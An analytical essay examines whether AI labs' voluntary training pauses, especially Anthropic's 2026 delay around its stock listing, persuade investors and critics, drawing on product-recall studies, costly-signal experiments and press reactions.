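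The cost might also show up in rivals' share prices, since customers who leave a lab will probably go to its rivals. SoftBank's shares fell 24% in about a week in November 2025, after Google released Gemini 3.0 to good reviews, so investors do react when one lab seems to gain on another. Alphabet's shares rose more than 7% on 30 November 2026, which fits the idea that Google would benefit from Anthropic's delay. But Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, whose shares had just jumped, and investors were buying shares in most AI companies that day. If Google had taken customers from Anthropic, Anthropic's shares should have fallen.

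Investors also differ in how far ahead they look and what they hope to sell. In September, Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic's existing investors thought a slower rollout would not hurt near-term earnings because demand for its current models was strong. They were probably right about the near term, but their shares would also be worth more if buyers at the coming listing agreed.

### What investors infer from a voluntary recall

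There is much more data on product recalls than on AI pauses, and studies of recalls show how much a fall in share value can differ from the direct cost of a safety measure. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders lost substantially more from drug and car recalls than it cost to replace or repair the products, perhaps because the recalls damaged the companies' reputations. Competitors' shares also fell, although one might expect competitors to win customers. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls after correcting problems in the data and found little evidence of significant losses. Even with many recalls to average, the result depended on details such as which recalls the researchers included and how they dated them.

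In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) used event studies to compare companies that responded proactively to safety problems with companies that responded more passively. They examined recalls under the US Consumer Product Safety Commission from 1996 to 2007. Proactive recalls had a more negative effect on share prices than passive ones, regardless of the characteristics of the company and the product.

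Chen and colleagues think investors took a proactive recall as evidence of a severe problem. A company that hurries to recall a product may know that waiting would be worse, so investors expect large losses. On this explanation, the additional fall in the share price reflects investors' revised estimate of how bad the defect is rather than the cost of acting early, and the company might have lost even more if it had waited.

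If investors treated AI labs the same way, a voluntary pause would lower a lab's share price more than an equally expensive government-ordered one, because investors would wonder what the lab had found. Amodei's statement that no specific incident had prompted Anthropic's delay may have prevented some of that suspicion. An outsider who judged the cost of a pause by the share price would then overestimate it for a lab that kept its reasons private and underestimate it for one that reassured investors.

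The comparison with recalls has limits. Investors have good reason to expect repair bills and lawsuits after a recall, because people already own the product, often with a known defect, and some may have been injured. When a training run is delayed, nobody has used the model yet, and investors might see the delay as ordinary preparation, especially if they have read in a prospectus that it was coming. Chen and colleagues could also compare 12 years of recalls by listed companies, whereas two of the three training halts of 2026 took place at OpenAI, which has no listed shares.

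## Does seeing the cost change what outsiders believe?

Outsiders who can see the cost of a pause will draw different conclusions from it. In experiments on signals between states, costly acts changed some people's minds much more than others', and in one study they had the most effect on people who needed the least persuading. The reactions to Anthropic in 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. A few critics complained that they could see no sacrifice, but most raised objections that would have applied even if Anthropic had taken a large loss.

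### The same signal, read differently

The standard theory treats a signal's cost as fixed, whoever observes it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) questioned this in *The Price of Peace*, using two survey experiments with the American public about relations with Iran. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

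Policymakers respond to costs too, but some more than others. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a country seemed to the politicians and to the public. How credible the politicians found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

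People who reason correctly can still disagree about a lab after seeing what a pause cost it. In an invented example, a trusting outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a lab is sincere about safety, and a sceptical one thinks there is a 10% chance. Both believe that a sincere lab would pause 60% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. When the lab pauses, the trusting outsider's estimate rises to 92% and the sceptic's to 25%. The lab then publishes a large loss from the pause, and both decide that an insincere lab would have paused at that cost only 5% of the time, not 20%. Their estimates rise to 98% and 57%.

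The sceptic might instead think that an insincere lab would pause just as often, because pausing helps it win laws that hurt its rivals. The sceptic would then stay at 10% however large the loss is, and the gap between the two outsiders would grow from 70 percentage points to 88. To change this sceptic's mind, the lab would have to show that it gains little from the laws.

The results about states only partly apply to AI labs. A survey experiment describes the costly act to its participants, but the public has to rely on the lab's own account of what a pause cost, if the lab gives a figure. The experiments may therefore overstate how much a real pause would persuade people. On the other hand, most Americans have heard about Iran for decades, while many know little about Anthropic, so their opinions of Anthropic may be weaker and easier to change. This is less likely to be true of the politicians,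 investors and commentators who argue about AI in public.

### When the sender is a company

People can explain almost anything a company does as an attempt to make money. In *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006) found that good works improved a company's image when consumers thought its motives were sincere, did nothing when the motives were unclear, and hurt its image when the motives seemed insincere. Consumers were more suspicious when the cause offered the company an obvious benefit, especially if they heard about the good works from the company itself. A company could overcome this suspicion by spending more on the cause than on advertising it.

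Anthropic's November announcement had both features that made consumers suspicious. A safer model plainly benefits the company that sells it, and the news came from an essay by its chief executive. The spending result is more encouraging for labs, because it suggests that consumers weigh what a company gives up against the publicity it gets. They could compare the two because they knew both amounts, but Anthropic published no figure for the cost of its delay.

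Admitting self-interest may help more than denying it. *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Forehand and Grier, 2003) found that people judged a company most harshly when it claimed purely public-spirited motives although its own benefit was obvious. They judged it less harshly when it acknowledged the benefit. A lab could say openly, for example, that better security also stops rivals from stealing its models. Neither study involved a company that gave up sales, so they are better evidence of how people judge motives than of how people would react to a particular loss.

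Surveys suggest that labs start with little public trust. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Both surveys predate the pauses of 2026, and neither included a direct question about motives, so some respondents may have doubted the labs' competence rather than their intentions.

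Job candidates seem easier to convince. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care.

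### The case that people would notice a pause

Supporters of a unilateral pause point to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April. They argue that governments took so much notice because a company was giving up revenue and market share, not just because the model was good at hacking. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, called for a national AI safety institute in response to the model. A lab that stopped developing more capable models for three months, moved all its resources to safety and let outsiders verify that it had done so would be giving up far more. Supporters therefore expect a pause to attract far more attention and to put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow.

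The Mythos case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic revealed the model's abilities and its decision to withhold the model at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that it was the abilities that prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Outsiders could also learn what Mythos Preview did because some companies were using it, whereas a lab that delays training has no model to show them.

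Supporters add that a pause might not hurt Anthropic financially, since refusing the Pentagon's terms seems to have helped its reputation more than it hurt its business. But if people notice a pause because it is expensive, as supporters first argued, they should be less impressed once they learn that it paid for itself. The two arguments are consistent only if the cost is obvious at the start and the reward is uncertain and comes later. One objection is that the Pentagon dispute is a poor guide to the effects of a pause. It was fairly easy to predict that customers would stay with Anthropic after the refusal, but it is much harder to explain why they would stay if its models stopped improving.

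Another objection is that a lab can announce a unilateral pause only once, so it would waste the gesture if no other lab followed. Lab employees have encouraged doubts about unilateral pauses. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. In it, they acknowledge that competition prevents any single lab from slowing down alone. An outsider who believes them should find a unilateral pause impressive. But if the lab then seems to lose nothing, the same outsider may conclude that it never paused.

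The strongest objection is that people won't trust a pause if they don't know what prompted it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid", and many people did not accept this as a reason. A lab that gave up billions of dollars because its safety techniques were "not yet adequate" would face the same problem. Some outsiders would conclude that the pause was an irrational business decision, and a very large loss would strengthen that impression.

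Some critics think a lab should first try every fix it has, then let outside evaluators and rival labs examine the evidence that the fixes failed. The lab could also present this evidence to lawmakers with a draft policy. People would learn something about the danger from the evidence, so it would persuade them in a way that seeing what the lab loses by pausing could not. But the lab might have to reveal methods that help others build the dangerous system.

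By this standard, OpenAI gave outsiders a better reason for its August halt than Anthropic gave for its November delay. The break-in at Hugging Face was public, and anyone could understand why a company might stop training afterwards. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. That makes it look more voluntary but leaves people wondering why Anthropic needed it.

### June: a proposal with nothing to give up

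Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock-market listing on 1 June 2026. Three days later it published an essay on the option of a pause by Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. Brian Buntz (2026) immediately connected the two events in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, which discussed the proposal alongside the company's new $965 billion valuation and the pressure for quarterly revenue that a listing would bring.

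The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*, a summary of a Business Insider report, collects other reactions. The table's last column shows whether each critic's objection concerned cost.

| Critic | Main objection | Was it about cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, AI researcher | Anthropic wants credit for caution while it rushes ahead | Yes: he called the idea "cost-free" |
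| Jen Zhu Scott, Power Dynamics | Anthropic is running out of computing and energy | Indirectly: a lab short of computing gives up less |
| Francesco Bianchi, Johns Hopkins University | A freeze is convenient for the market leader | Indirectly: the leader might gain |
| Kylan Gibbs, Inworld | Anthropic wants to shape regulation in its favour | No |
| Luis Garicano, London School of Economics | Labs want to restrict open-weight models, which threaten their profits | No |
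| David Sacks, investor | Labs frighten people and then race ahead anyway | No |
| Tae Kim, technology journalist | Anthropic is spreading fear | No |
| Andrew Hall, Stanford University | A pause might not work for Chinese companies or open-source models | No |

Marcus was right that Anthropic gave up nothing by publishing the essay. A company spokesperson said that Anthropic was not calling for a pause, only for leading labs to have systems that would make one possible. The June reactions therefore show what people suspected before Anthropic had given anything up. Most named something Anthropic stood to gain, and only Marcus said outright that it was giving up nothing.

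### November: a delay with no price attached

The 30 November delay is a better test because Anthropic, by its own account, did give something up. The newsletter Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic's products had kept arriving on schedule and said that investors did not seem to have treated six weeks as a loss. It also made the six weeks look small by comparing them with a larger sacrifice. Amodei had written on X in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches did not give Anthropic much credit for those four months.

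In *Anthropic no quiere que frenemos la IA*, a columnist for the Spanish technology site Xataka doesn't quite believe Amodei's calls to slow down, because Anthropic keeps releasing advanced models. A training delay could not have answered this objection for months, since models trained earlier were still coming out. The columnist also thinks Anthropic has built its brand on fear of AI, which a delay for safety reasons would only reinforce.

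Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column by David Strom, hardly mentions cost. Strom argues that Amodei wants a law under which auditors with ties to Anthropic would oversee every American lab. He also quotes an X user who accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule by six weeks and presenting the failure as restraint.

Other critics thought that Anthropic was doing too little. Nolan reported that, a few days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A six-week delay followed by more training would not meet that demand, however much the delay cost Anthropic.

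Readers friendlier to Anthropic counted costs that the critics ignored. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers to safety work and improving its security. He already believed that Amodei had worried about safety since before founding the company. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought that faking a pause would ruin Anthropic's reputation for very little gain, unless superintelligence was only months away. Both resemble the trusting outsider in the example, who needed little persuading. We can't tell from a few comments whether the delay changed anyone's mind, because people who already liked Anthropic may have been more willing to defend it.

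### Would a published loss have answered the critics?

A credible figure for the cost would probably have changed the view expressed in Tech Trenches. Its author already believes the prospectus's account of the delay, and an estimate of lost revenue in a similar filing would have some of the same credibility. If there had been a pause in June, a credible figure would also have answered Marcus's complaint about cost, but not his complaint that the essay was "perfectly timed for the IPO".

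Anthropic could not answer the X user with any cost figure, because a missed schedule costs as much as a deliberate delay. It would need a dated schedule and proof that it was ready to start training in November.

Strom and Gibbs could treat the loss as an investment in favourable laws. To answer them, a lab would have to show that it lost more than it could expect to gain. In the earlier example, the pause made a law more likely, which was worth $5 billion to the lab. A published loss of $2 billion would look like a good investment, and even a loss of $10 billion would persuade only critics who accepted the $5 billion estimate. Strom's concern about the auditors is easier to address, for instance by letting a government agency choose them.

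Sacks's statements before and after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon are a rough test of whether a visible cost changes a determined critic's mind. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him saying in May 2025 that Anthropic's warnings served an agenda, and accusing the company in October 2025 of "regulatory capture". Four months later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost business, a loss outsiders could verify. In August 2026 Sacks was still warning of regulatory capture. As a former White House adviser, he was not a neutral judge of a company in a dispute with the administration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei seemed resigned to such critics, writing that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation got it accused of hype and regulatory capture.

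The same refusal did persuade itbb, who wrote in June that Anthropic had accepted a real loss for a safety position and was not simply being hypocritical. But itbb still doubted that Anthropic would stop training a model. That doubt seems reasonable, because a company that will give up a contract over how the military uses its model may not be willing to fall behind its competitors in building the next one.

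An outsider can accept that a company has borne a cost and remain unconvinced, as Mowshowitz does. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, but he finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why the company can build powerful AI safely, or why it would notice if it couldn't. He asks for a better safety case. A bigger loss would be stronger evidence of Amodei's sincerity, but sincerity is not his main doubt.

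Some outsiders care more about a company's commitments than about its losses. According to itbb, a prediction market's odds that Anthropic's scaling policy would ever lead it to pause fell from roughly a third to about 2% by June, dropping at each revision of the policy. The February 2026 revision removed the commitment to pause. These traders became more doubtful because Anthropic was weakening its commitments, although no pause had caused it any losses. The November delay did not restore a binding commitment, since Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

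### When the shares go up

A rising share price can make a real sacrifice look profitable. According to Nolan's headline, Anthropic had paused and its shares had jumped on the news, and Ortutay's report ended with the day's gain. Most of that gain probably had other causes, but a reader of either story would have seen a company announce a sacrifice and become more valuable within hours. The people who made the decision presumably became richer too, since founders usually hold much of their wealth in their company's shares.

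Anthropic's sincerity depends on what it expected when it chose to delay. It had decided by 26 October, before it had a public share price, and it could not have known that AI shares would rally on the day of the essay. Because nobody predicted the rise, it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had learned from experience that investors reward restraint.

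There is some reason to think that Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute raised its valuation. itbb notes that the valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and May, while newspapers were covering the dispute as a story about trust. Revenue was growing very quickly in those months, so the refusal may have contributed little. But a lab that believes such refusals raise its value has a selfish reason to refuse again, and outsiders should give it less credit the next time.

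itbb doubts that investors reward restraint in training in the same way, because they can't see it. SaferAI, an independent group that grades how AI developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, and the company's valuation kept climbing. If investors ignore what happens in training, a lab has little financial reason to fake a training delay for them, at least until its chief executive publishes an essay about it.

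If a lab's share price rises, publishing its lost revenue might not convince outsiders that the pause was costly. In the earlier example of a late launch, the lab gave up about $4.1 billion over three quarters. If Anthropic had announced a loss of that size on 30 November, many readers would have compared it with the $190 billion that its market value gained that day. The comparison would be unfair, but it would make the loss look small, at about 2% of the gain.
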